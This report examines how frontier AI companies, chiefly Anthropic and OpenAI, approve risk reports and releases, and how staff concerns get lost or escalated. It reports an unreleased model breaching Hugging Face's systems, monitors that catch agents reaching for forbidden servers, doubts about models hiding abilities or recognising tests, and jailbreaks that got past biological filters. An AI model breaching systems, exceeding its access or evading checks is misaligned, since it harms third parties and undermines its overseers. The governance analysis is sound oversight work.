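# Internal escalation and reporting incentives in frontier AI safety sign-off

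## What a safety sign-off is and how risk information reaches it

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time. A few companies build these models, and each largely decides for itself whether a new one is safe enough to train further, use internally or release to customers. A safety sign-off is the formal decision by named people that the company may take one of those steps, or that its written risk assessment is adequate. The people who sign have rarely tested the model themselves, so they rely on what the staff who tested it write down and pass on.

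Many of these companies set out their rules in a published safety framework. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. By early 2026, 11 other companies had published their own, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI.

A framework usually contains approval gates, points at which work may not continue until someone signs off. At an ordinary gate, the people in charge weigh the evidence and then choose what to do, while at a binding gate the company has already fixed the consequence, such as pausing training if tests show a stated ability. A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability in a model that triggers extra safeguards or review. The best-known binding gate was Anthropic's early commitment to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models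 reached the next level. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, required a model to be far from the thresholds or have the matching safeguards before release, but allowed interim measures while the company built those safeguards. Williams and Freund also point to an escape clause that applied if competitors went ahead without similar protections. Anthropic dropped the pause commitment in February 2026.

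### From training to release

A company planning a new model might set a threshold for biological weapons, treating the model as dangerous if it can guide a person with basic scientific training through making one. The first sign-off comes before training. There is no model to test yet, so the executives judge from the previous model, forecasts and the state of the company's security. They can order a delay even if nothing has gone wrong. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from November 2026 to January to meet a higher safety standard, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the decision.

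Once the model exists, a team runs evaluations, which are structured tests of what it can do. Suppose the team sets a laboratory-planning task that the model solves on one attempt in five. A determined user would try more than once. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. The company's warning line is 50 per cent, so whether the model crosses it depends on how many attempts the team allows. The team is short of time and records the single-attempt figure of 20 per cent. One tester notices the problem and writes it down.

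Anthropic (2026) acknowledges a gap of this kind on its page of policy updates. In the first year of its policy, some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as taking the best of several answers or prompting the model to reason step by step. The company judged the risk of a substantial underestimate to be low, but it was assessing its own tests.

Specialists then decide what the scores mean. In the imagined company, the biologists could treat the tester's note as a warning, or they could reason that a novice would not recognise the one right answer among nine wrong ones. Both interpretations are defensible, and real evidence is often as ambiguous. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), written by the Anthropic employee who led the policy's rewriting, describes such a "grey zone". Anthropic switched on stronger protections in May 2025 because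 it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from its models was low. More than nine months later, after a randomised controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A specialist who has to decide whether a model crosses a threshold in those conditions can favour the convenient answer without writing anything false.

The wording of a threshold can leave still more to judgement. The threshold for automated research in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is met if either the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or the company observes or expects AI progress at double the normal pace, plausibly in large part because of automation. Doubling the pace means fitting two years of progress into one. If a normal year brings ninefold progress, from a threefold increase in computing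 power and a threefold gain in efficiency, a year at double pace would bring 81-fold progress (9 × 9). No single test produces that number, so someone has to estimate how fast the field would have moved without much help from AI, and then judge what caused the difference.

Informed people have disagreed about whether Anthropic had reached its own risk thresholds. The research organisation METR, which had access to non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Days after the review appeared, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated research. It based this determination on what it expected from future models, according to the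 filing quoted by Zinner in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). The day before, it had published its view that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's expected rate of progress, but an executive who heard only one would form a different view of the risk depending on which it was.

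The specialists' memos then go to the drafter of the risk report, the company's written assessment of the risks its models pose and of why it is proceeding. The drafter has to condense the memos, so the tester's note, by now a remark in one of them, may get a sentence under "limitations" or be left out. Risk reports are long. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August, the summary of findings begins on page 9, while the limitations of the analysis of misaligned models begin on page 67. Those limitations include the possibility that models have stronger covert abilities, and recognise tests more often, than the company believes. Someone who reads only the summary will learn of such doubts only if the drafter included them there.

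Suppose a reviewer of the draft asks why the team allowed only a single attempt. The question matters only if it reaches someone who can order another test. Escalation means passing a concern or finding to someone with more authority to act on it, so a comment to the drafter is not escalation. The drafter may agree completely but have no power to move the launch date, and mark the comment as resolved. A company can shorten the route from reviewers to decision-makers. Anthropic's procedure sends internal feedback to the decision-makers along with the report, and Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has begun working with embedded outside evaluators.

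The executives now decide whether to release the model. At Anthropic, they are the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the official responsible for carrying out the policy. In the imagined company, they may approve the release without learning about repeated attempts, or they may know about them and approve it anyway because they trust the safeguards or a rival is about to launch. Better reporting helps with the first problem but does little about the second, which would require a binding gate or another person with the power to refuse.

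The board of directors is often the last to receive risk information. If it receives a decision and its supporting report together, directors can ask questions, but customers may already be using the model. Anthropic informs its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from management with oversight powers, after executives have approved a risk report. It requires their explicit approval only when the case for proceeding relies heavily on comparison with the risks from other developers.

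The tester's doubt can be lost along this path even if nobody lies. If five people in turn each pass it on 90 per cent of the time, it reaches the end about 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵). These figures are invented, and the real probabilities are unlikely to be independent, because people who share a deadline tend to drop the same doubts.

Some of the loss is ordinary forgetting and summarising. Some of it is employee silence, which means withholding a concern about work from people who could act on it. A tester is silent in this sense if they remember the note but keep quiet because the launch is on Thursday, but not if they forget it. The finished risk report looks the same in both cases, so silence is hard to measure from documents alone.

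### What staff may report

The tester's note is a finding about the model, meaning evidence that it can do something dangerous or that it behaves in ways its makers did not intend. A handful of specialists usually know of such a finding first, and few people outside their team could reconstruct it. Often nobody is to blame, since a model can acquire an ability in training that no one set out to give it. The finding may still have severe consequences for the company, because capability thresholds, and any binding gates behind them, depend on such findings.

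An incident is an event that causes harm or defeats a safeguard, and a near miss is an event that could have done so but did not. Suppose an engineer leaves a test environment connected to the internet, and a colleague cuts the connection just before the model reaches an outside computer. The people on shift know about it, and the engineer is the obvious person to blame. The company would probably investigate and fix the fault, and order a wider halt only if the fault turned up elsewhere. Since a near miss has no victim to complain, the company may depend on the person who made the mistake to report it.

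In a noncompliance report, a staff member reports that the company's conduct may breach its own safety policy. Anyone who has read the policy and seen the work may be able to make one, and the person they accuse may be their own manager or the official who normally receives such reports. The report leads to an inquiry into colleagues, which brings a risk of retaliation. The breach itself may be harmless. For example, the shortfalls that Anthropic disclosed in 2024 included a round of evaluations that it finished three days late. Conversely, a company that has followed every rule can still discover that its model is dangerous.

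The same event can be reported in more than one way. If the imagined company's policy requires repeated attempts, the tester can present the note as evidence about the model or as a complaint that the evaluation team broke the rules. Evidence goes to the biologists and could delay the release, while a complaint goes to whoever handles noncompliance and puts the tester's own teammates under investigation. A tester who wants only a second test has good reason to avoid the complaint, even though the policy entitles them to make it.

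### Who bears the cost of a report

Arguments about sign-off often confuse the consequences of a report for the person who makes it with its consequences for the project or company. The person may displease a manager, be promoted more slowly, gain a reputation for alarmism or, at worst, be fired. If the report triggers a delay, the project or company may release products late, lose revenue and fall behind competitors.

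The personal risk of reporting a problem can be out of proportion to the disruption the report causes the company. An evaluator whose job is to produce a score may suffer nothing for producing a worrying one, even if it delays a launch for months. A junior employee who reports a manager for skipping a required review may endanger their career over a lapse the company could fix in an afternoon.

Karnofsky's account mainly concerns harm to the company as a whole. He writes that under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have been "extremely damaging to the company", because it would have led to a unilateral pause or slowdown with little public benefit that he could see. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the abilities in question, though he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls. His account is first-hand,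 but he was arguing for a change of policy, and what he describes does not establish that the pressure altered any result.

A delay that costs the company money can also hurt the employee who reported the risk. Employees may hold shares in the company, and colleagues who have spent months on the model will remember who stopped it. The two problems still need different remedies. A rule against retaliation protects the reporter but doesn't reduce the company's losses from a delay. Removing an automatic pause reduces those losses but doesn't help an employee with a vindictive manager. Heavy consequences could also encourage reporting, since staff have little reason to report a risk if they expect nothing to happen.

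### Three views of how to arrange sign-off

Advocates of binding rules and central approval want the company to fix the consequences of a dangerous finding in advance and give the decision to a central authority, because they expect managers under commercial pressure to find reasons to avoid following anything looser. Advocates of candid risk reports without automatic penalties, including Karnofsky, want assessors to describe the danger as they see it. They expect assessors to be more honest when no conclusion obliges the company to damage itself. Advocates of local authority want the people closest to the work to be able to approve or stop a risky step, because those people see trouble first and can act before anyone has summarised it.

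## How AI companies decide on releases and risk reports

Executives at both Anthropic and OpenAI decide whether to release a model. Anthropic's chief executive shares the decision with the Responsible Scaling Officer, while OpenAI's chief executive receives a recommendation from an internal safety group and may reject it.

A safety reviewer can have a right to advise or a right to block. The decision-maker may go ahead despite an adviser's objection, but work cannot continue until a reviewer with a right to block agrees. In the imagined company, an adviser who read the tester's note could recommend a second test with repeated attempts, and a reviewer with a right to block could hold back the release until the team had run that test.

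### How Anthropic approves a risk report

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026. It was the fourth revision since February, when the company rewrote the policy partly out of concern that if it paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace. Risk reports are now the main documents in the process. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months instead of with each new model. Each report covers all the models it has released to the public as of a chosen date, no more than 30 days before publication. The report also covers models that only Anthropic's staff use, if the company determines that they pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in an earlier report. Any internal model that carries out large-scale, fully autonomous research is included.

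At Anthropic, internal specialists assess the risks and draft the report. Other staff then comment on the draft, and the company asks them to look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and points that need more evidence. It usually consults trusted outsiders as well. The drafters may change the report in response but do not have to.

In the imagined company, the drafter marked a reviewer's question about repeated attempts as resolved, and nobody with the power to order a second test saw it. Under Anthropic's procedure, the chief executive and the RSO receive the comments with the report, so both should see that question. But they do not have to answer it, and Anthropic does not specify whether they receive every comment in full or only a summary. If a long draft gets hundreds of comments, they could still miss an important one.

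The chief executive and the RSO decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether any training or release plans that depend on it can go ahead. If both must agree, either can block approval. The policy contains no procedure for resolving a disagreement between them, and it does not specify who appoints or can remove the RSO. An RSO whom the chief executive could dismiss might find it hard to refuse a launch.

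The RSO also oversees how the company carries out the policy, including whether the work gets enough resources, and checks major contracts against it. The RSO proposes changes to the policy, settles questions about its meaning, and receives reports that the company may have broken it. The official who approves a release may therefore also have decided how to read the rule that applies to it. Anthropic guards against the most obvious conflict of interest by requiring that at least one board member receive any staff complaint about the RSO's own conduct.

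Anthropic has given the post of Responsible Scaling Officer to senior executives. In October 2024, *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* announced that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, would succeed Sam McCandlish, also a co-founder and the chief technology officer. Executives in these jobs understand the models well and have the standing to stop a project. But they also help run the company that wants to release the models, so neither man was an independent reviewer.

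Once the two executives have approved a risk report, they send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust with their decisions and the internal comments. Neither body normally votes on the report, but both must approve it if an argument about marginal risk, Anthropic's term for the risk its own release would add, plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. For example, Anthropic might conclude that its new model could help terrorists, but that three competitors already sell models that are just as helpful. The danger would be high, but Anthropic's release might add little to it.

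A risk report could justify going ahead partly by comparison with competitors without needing a board vote, as long as that argument did not play a major role, but it would have to disclose more. When Anthropic judges that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead even partly by comparison with other developers, the report must compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with theirs. It must also set out the benefits of continuing and what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Anthropic does not specify who judges how large a role the argument played, though the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) normally interprets the policy.

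This gives the executives a mild reason to conclude that the risk is low. A report with that conclusion needs only their two approvals, while one that concludes the risk is high and cites competitors may also need the agreement of the board and the LTBT. Needing that agreement is a much lighter consequence than a pause, since both bodies may well give it.

The LTBT gained other powers in April 2026, when version 3.2 began requiring Anthropic to brief it regularly, conduct an external review of a risk report if the LTBT requests one, and get its approval for the choice of reviewers. These powers let the LTBT get a second opinion, but not delay a release while it waits for one. Under the current timetable, outside reviewers receive the report within a week after the board and the LTBT do, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. Their comments could therefore arrive 37 days after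 the board and the LTBT receive the report, and even longer after the executives approve it. Anthropic hopes to eventually complete these reviews before the board and the LTBT consider a report.

The board has more control over the rules than over particular decisions. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, which need the board's approval after it consults the Long-Term Benefit Trust. In 2024, Anthropic decided that asking the board to approve safety tests in advance was less practical than asking staff to show, for each model, that it was far enough from the thresholds, because the most accurate tests change too often. This makes sense for technical details, but it means the board depends on others to tell it whether the tests were any good.

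### What happens between Anthropic's reports

Risk reports come months apart, so one approval can support several later decisions. If Anthropic published reports in January and July, a model released in March might not have its own report. Anthropic publishes a separate analysis between reports if a newly released model is significantly more capable than any model whose main risks it has already analysed publicly.

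After Anthropic determines that a model already in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has analysed, the company has 30 days to publish an analysis. Staff may have worked with the model for weeks before anyone makes that determination. A tester who reports an alarming result may start the 30-day period, but if the tester says nothing, it may not start until someone else notices the danger. Anthropic's next risk report must review how the company decided to use such models and whether those decisions still seem reasonable, but by then the period of greatest uncertainty may have passed.

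The longer schedule does help the people who write the assessments, because they are more likely to run a second experiment when they have more time. In 2024, Anthropic changed its main testing interval from three months to six because the shorter one had led teams to favour frequent evaluations over thorough ones. In July 2026, it introduced the cut-off date for risk reports partly so that drafters would not have to add very recent developments at short notice.

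The policy also retains two conditional commitments to delay. The first applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model past its threshold for automated research and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic must then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has or is about to have such a model can make that argument. Anthropic must then delay its own models as needed until its protections are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances.

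These two commitments are formally binding gates, but they depend on evidence about other companies, which Anthropic expects it will often lack. Finding that its own model is dangerous is not enough to trigger either one. Both also refer to a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research. Anthropic told investors it had met that threshold, but the statement was about its expected rate of progress, so it may not have satisfied this wording.

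Until July 2026, Anthropic had to share the unredacted version of its risk reports with all its regular-clearance staff. It now has to share that version with at least 200 employees, while the rest of the regular-clearance staff receive one with minimal redactions. The company attributed the change to its growth and to some information that matters for the assessment but is too sensitive to share widely. It relies on readers of the full version to object if the public version omits something important, but does not specify how it chooses those readers. A junior tester without access to the full version might be unable to find out whether it included their warning.

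Williams and Freund welcome the reports for improving transparency but point out that they still rely largely on the company's own account of itself. Anthropic also commissions a third-party review about once a year to check whether it followed its main procedures. The review could reveal, for example, that the company had failed to collect internal comments, but it would not determine whether executives were right to dismiss any they received.

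### How OpenAI reaches a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 15 April 2025) covers three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI is concerned with severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to such harm, and the "Critical" threshold if it opens a qualitatively new route. High models need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

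A planned launch triggers the review, rather than a fixed date. OpenAI applies the framework to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold, if no existing safeguards report addresses the risks. This includes frontier models it plans to release, and AI agents it uses only internally if they substantially advance what such systems can do. An existing model can also need another review if the company significantly changes how people can use it, such as by releasing the model's weights, the numbers someone would need to run it on their own computers.

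Staff begin with automated tests, for which OpenAI has set warning thresholds in advance. They put the results into a capabilities report, along with any observations that should affect how people interpret them, such as the tester's note. OpenAI wants its tests to approximate everything a determined attacker could get out of the model, and treats any single round of results as a lower bound on the model's capabilities. By that standard, a 20 per cent success rate from one attempt would be the wrong figure to use if an attacker could easily make ten attempts.

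The capabilities report goes to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The SAG can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold, that it has not, or that it needs deeper study, for example by outside experts or through laboratory experiments. If scores on the automated tests stay below their warning lines, the group may recommend no further action. The tester's note therefore matters most when the official score looks reassuring, because the SAG might not look further without it.

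OpenAI's framework does not specify which team writes the capabilities report. The preparedness team is an obvious candidate, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a *Financial Times* report that the company had disbanded it in July 2026. OpenAI disputed this and said that the team remained. A reorganisation would not necessarily weaken the assessments, but staff have to know who collects their findings.

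If a model has crossed a threshold, staff prepare a second document describing the safeguards, how well they work and what risk remains. The SAG then recommends deployment, asks for more tests, or finds the safeguards inadequate and proposes changes. OpenAI instructs the group to make its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still reducing the risk of severe harm. This instruction could lead the group to propose limiting access to a few customers when a general release would be too dangerous. It could also discourage members from recommending a long delay when they are unsure whether a smaller measure would work.

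OpenAI's chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. They can decide without the participation of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). OpenAI says the group has no ability to "filibuster", meaning that it cannot stop a launch by withholding its advice. The leadership it advises appoints the SAG's members for one-year terms, which leadership may renew, and also appoints the chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs.

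Advice can still influence the outcome. OpenAI documents the SAG's decisions and reasoning, so an executive who rejected a recommendation would leave a record that the board could examine. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require information from management, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. But OpenAI does not require the board's approval before a launch, so the directors may have to stop a release that has already begun. They can withdraw a model from OpenAI's servers but can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

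The framework also contains firmer rules than Anthropic's current policy. OpenAI commits not to release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. If a model is Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet the standard for that level. These rules set out what must happen if safeguards are judged inadequate, but the chief executive, whose plans that judgement would disrupt, makes the final decision on whether they are adequate.

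OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the release of a model rated Critical if the safeguards are adequate. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first model to reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity and needed stronger safeguards. In November, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, the company gave a small group of vetted customers access to another model with that rating. The rating changes what staff must show before they proceed and how much work that takes.

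### New rules after the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The *Preparedness Framework* focuses on whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are adequate. But the breach showed that a model can cause damage during training or testing, before anyone has asked for permission to release it.

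Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that, in response, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research systems for work that could execute code or use tools capable of reaching the internet. It later built a more restricted way to execute code and assessed each job before letting it resume. For two weeks, it also suspended reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful behaviour) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in August.

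These restrictions worked as approval gates for individual pieces of research. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that researchers could not proceed with their work for "as long as it takes" to meet the new requirements. A team could restart its work by improving its security, which gave it a reason to find and fix weaknesses, but also to play down any that were hard to fix.

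OpenAI set a separate rule for alarms during training and testing. Software monitors what models do and passes suspicious activity to automated investigators. When the software flags an agent trying to enter a forbidden server, for example, OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes. If the incident looks serious, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams, who have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, so the agent could continue for about an hour after the software first flagged it.

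The rule covers reinforcement learning and tests in which models use tools, for all models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. After OpenAI determined on 7 August that Astra might have Critical abilities, it extended the rule to all of Astra's work with tools. Help Net Security reports that the monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

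Under the 30-minute rule, unresolved doubt stops the work, whereas at an ordinary release gate it might not delay the launch. The teams that receive the alert can act without waiting for a formal release decision, and no employee has to accuse a colleague to start the process. But the software can only detect problems in what a model does. A person still has to report other problems, such as an evaluator allowing too few attempts or a drafter removing a caveat from a risk report.

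OpenAI also began to rewrite the framework, a plan Constantin (2026) reported on 18 August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, much of the document dates back to 2023, and OpenAI's models were approaching or crossing thresholds first set out there. The company presented the changes as part of a broader tightening of standards, not solely as a response to the breach. In the 2025 version, OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached a Critical level, but it still applied the existing framework when it rated Astra Critical two weeks after announcing the rewrite.

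On 29 September, OpenAI proposed practices for reinforcement learning that included tamper-proof records of what agents do and a system that alerts a person on call and automatically pauses a run. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, these guidelines did not cover internal or external deployment. OpenAI said it aspired to safety cases, which are structured written arguments that a system is safe enough. It also said it was still working on a framework to codify the practices.

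OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, extends the approach to research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model needs a safety review to advance from one stage to the next. OpenAI may take the resulting judgement to the SAG but does not commit to doing so every time. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process. The same month, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that outside assessors would begin working inside the company.

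In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. It still used the *Preparedness Framework* as the basis for managing the most serious risks. Staff may therefore have to consult several documents to find out which rule applies to a particular test, at least until OpenAI completes its rewrite.

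### Anthropic and OpenAI compared

The table compares Anthropic's July 2026 policy with OpenAI's April 2025 framework. It leaves out the rules OpenAI added after the Hugging Face breach.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who drafts? | Internal specialists | Not specified |
| Who decides? | The chief executive and the RSO | The chief executive or someone they designate |
| Who can block? | Either executive, if both must agree; also the board and the LTBT when comparison with competitors plays a major role | The chief executive; the board can reverse the decision |
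| Who advises? | Staff who comment on the draft, and usually trusted outsiders | The SAG, which may seek independent expert opinions |
| What triggers review? | A schedule of three to six months, with extra analyses for significantly more capable or riskier models | A deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks existing safeguards reports do not address |
| Does it cover internal use? | Yes, for models that pose significantly greater risks | Yes, for significant new agents; Critical models also need safeguards during development |
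| What does the board see? | The approved report, the executives' decisions and internal comments | Its safety committee can see the processes, review decisions and require information |
| Does the company record dissent? | Internal comments travel with the report, but nobody has to answer them | OpenAI records the SAG's decision and reasoning, with no stated rule for minority views |

The companies record dissent differently, which could matter even if everyone acts in good faith. If four of seven SAG members considered a safeguard inadequate but the chair disagreed and recommended release, OpenAI's written rules would require a record of the group's decision and reasoning, but not a separate account of what the four believed. At Anthropic, a critical comment on the draft should reach the executives and the board even if only one person made it.

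The companies also differ in how much they tell other employees. Anthropic must give its regular-clearance staff a version of each risk report. OpenAI lets employees request a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, subject to limits on highly sensitive information. Employees who have to request information must first know it exists, and they may worry about how the request will look.

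OpenAI and Anthropic both allow competitors' behaviour to affect their own standards, under different conditions. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that a rival has released a dangerous model without comparable protections. It must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival. It does not need a board vote. Anthropic needs one when comparisons with competitors play a major role in its decision, which gives its directors an earlier say than OpenAI's, but its policy does not require its protections to be stronger than the rival's in that case.

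### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

These four companies published frameworks in 2025 that are less precise about who decides. In the February version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind said the appropriate governance bodies would approve its response to a dangerous capability. It named three internal councils as examples but did not specify which would decide in a given case. In September 2025, it extended its safety case reviews to large-scale internal deployments.

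Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 gave the release decision to a leadership team, which could approve a model, ask for more tests or require further safeguards. Under Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, from the same month, the executives in charge of its AI governance programme received a recommendation and could make the final decision or delegate it. Reviewers at both companies could inform the decision, but the leaders above them had the power to refuse a release.

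xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 relied on risk owners, people with responsibility for reducing particular dangers. An owner gives staff someone to approach with a concern about, say, biological weapons. But responsibility for a risk does not by itself include the power to stop a release, and an owner without that power would have to persuade whoever had it.

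## The case for binding rules and central approval

An xAI risk owner who cannot stop a release has to persuade someone who wants it to go ahead, perhaps days before the launch. Advocates of binding rules want a company to settle that argument before anyone knows which product would be delayed or how much the delay would cost.

### Why decide in advance

The tester in the imagined company put the model's chance of success in ten attempts at about 89 per cent. Suppose the company had decided a year earlier that testers must allow ten attempts, and that a result above 50 per cent would rule out a release until stronger safeguards were ready. The tester's result would then have blocked the release. Without such a rule, the executives have to decide in the week of the launch what the figure means. They might say that ten attempts is unrealistic, or that the task is easier than real laboratory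 work. Either could be true, but people who stand to lose a great deal by waiting may find these arguments more convincing than they would have a year before.

Karnofsky writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people expect AI companies to do the wrong thing when it matters and think that vague policies leave more room for motivated reasoning. He argues against rigid commitments but accepts that this worry is "fair as far as it goes".

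A rule also gives a worried tester less to prove. The tester only has to show that the team has not met the condition, rather than convince a manager that a delay is worth the money. A manager who still wants to go ahead has to ask for an exception. Karnofsky saw a mild version of this at Anthropic after the company wrote a report for its board and the public on its new safeguards. When staff considered changing a safeguard, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

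Outsiders can hold a company to a specific promise more easily than to a promise to weigh the risks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), writes that the fixed safety levels behind this promise were meant to bind Anthropic. The company would have to keep its promise even if that became expensive, or admit that it had not.

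### Why centralise approval

A team that takes a risk rarely suffers all of the harm if things go wrong. Suppose a customer complains that Anthropic's filters keep blocking legitimate biology questions. A sales team that grants an exemption keeps the customer, but if someone misuses the account, the public and the whole company are harmed. Someone responsible for all of Anthropic's risk has more reason to refuse.

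Risks also add up across a company. If 20 teams each accept an independent 1 per cent chance of a serious accident, the chance of at least one accident is about 18 per cent (1 − 0.99²⁰), even though each team could truthfully report that its own risk is small. Attackers can also choose where to attempt misuse, so blocking a dangerous question in Anthropic's own app achieves little if a partner company offers the same model without the filters.

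Central approval can also make clear who is responsible. If a dozen managers each approve part of a release, each can blame the others, whereas a board can question or replace one named official. That official may also be able to ask for things a department head cannot. Anthropic acknowledges in its current policy that safety work can require sacrifices from several parts of the company and conflict with its immediate commercial priorities.

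But if the official has no rule to apply, centralising approval only moves the discretion higher up, and one person's mistake then affects every product. Some critics therefore want to require more people's agreement. Williams and Freund suggest that the board should have to approve any model above a certain capability level before it is released, which they consider a relatively easy way to increase accountability. Mowshowitz would require the board, the LTBT, the chief executive and the RSO to approve any substantial increase in capabilities, and would like some technical staff to have a veto too.

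### How a rule drove the work on ASL-3

Anthropic's old policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The ASL-3 safeguards were mainly meant to stop people with modest skills and resources from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons, and to make the model's weights harder to steal. Anthropic activated them in May 2025.

Anthropic needed its models to withstand jailbreaks, which are requests worded or disguised so that a model answers a question it should refuse. Its researchers developed classifiers, software that screens users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. According to Karnofsky, they prioritized this work largely because of pressure from the policy.

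The classifiers then had to work in every product. Engineers had to build them into the company's systems and keep them fast and cheap to run. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers had blocked, decided who should get an exemption, and made sure partners selling Anthropic's models ran the same protections. These people worked in different departments, with different managers and different ideas about what was dangerous. The RSO took part in many of their decisions and met regularly with several departments to coordinate.

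Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models this resistant to jailbreaks without something very much like the old policy. He thinks some teams would have prioritized it and others would not, and the protection would have been weak because so many things had to go right. He led the effort to remove the policy's implied pause commitments, so he had little reason to exaggerate what they had achieved. But he also advised teams on meeting the ASL-3 commitments and reported to the RSO, so he was partly judging his own work. He is also unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

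His explanation of why the policy worked is a problem for advocates of binding gates. He thinks it worked mostly because everyone knew that the company had publicly declared a goal and that its leaders supported it. If he is right, the threat of a pause added little. Anthropic now relies on this idea in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published list of goals with no pause attached. By 2 April 2026, less than six weeks after introducing the Roadmap, Anthropic had met two of the goals: launching some ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on data retention. Neither is a good test of the idea, because starting a project or writing a report is much easier than getting several departments to accept slower or more expensive products.

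The old policy did less to drive work on the next level, ASL-4, which staff generally took to require defences against state-backed hackers. Karnofsky found that the urgency of ASL-3 had disappeared. The company could try projects that were unlikely to succeed, or improve its security gradually and hope that it would not have to meet the standard soon. An advocate of binding gates could reply that the rule had a second purpose, which was to stop the company if the work failed, and Anthropic dropped the commitment before that happened.

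Anthropic had already narrowed the security part of ASL-3 in the month it activated the safeguards. Staff had disagreed about whether the standard covered sophisticated employees with authorised access to the model weights. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders. The earlier text had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic called this a minor revision, but a critic could see it as weakening the standard just as the company had to meet it. Because the standard was in writing, though, Anthropic published the change, and critics could see exactly what it had removed.

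### How much was the jailbreak protection worth?

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, objected in a comment on Karnofsky's post that the protection did very little against a serious attacker. He estimated that someone could jailbreak essentially any model with about ten hours of effort, a tiny fraction of the time needed to build a biological weapon. He accepted that Anthropic might have met its ASL-3 commitments but thought it strange to call the result a success. He added that he had spent only about five hours thinking about the question and might be wrong.

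Other commenters corrected part of his evidence. The jailbreak he cited produced instructions for a chemical weapon, but Anthropic's ASL-3 announcement limited the extra protection to biological ones. One of the people behind the jailbreak confirmed the mistake, but added that the team later got past the biological filters too. This took about 40 hours, and Anthropic fixed the weakness after the team reported it. Another commenter pointed out that an attacker who has to send many requests to find a jailbreak is easier to catch.

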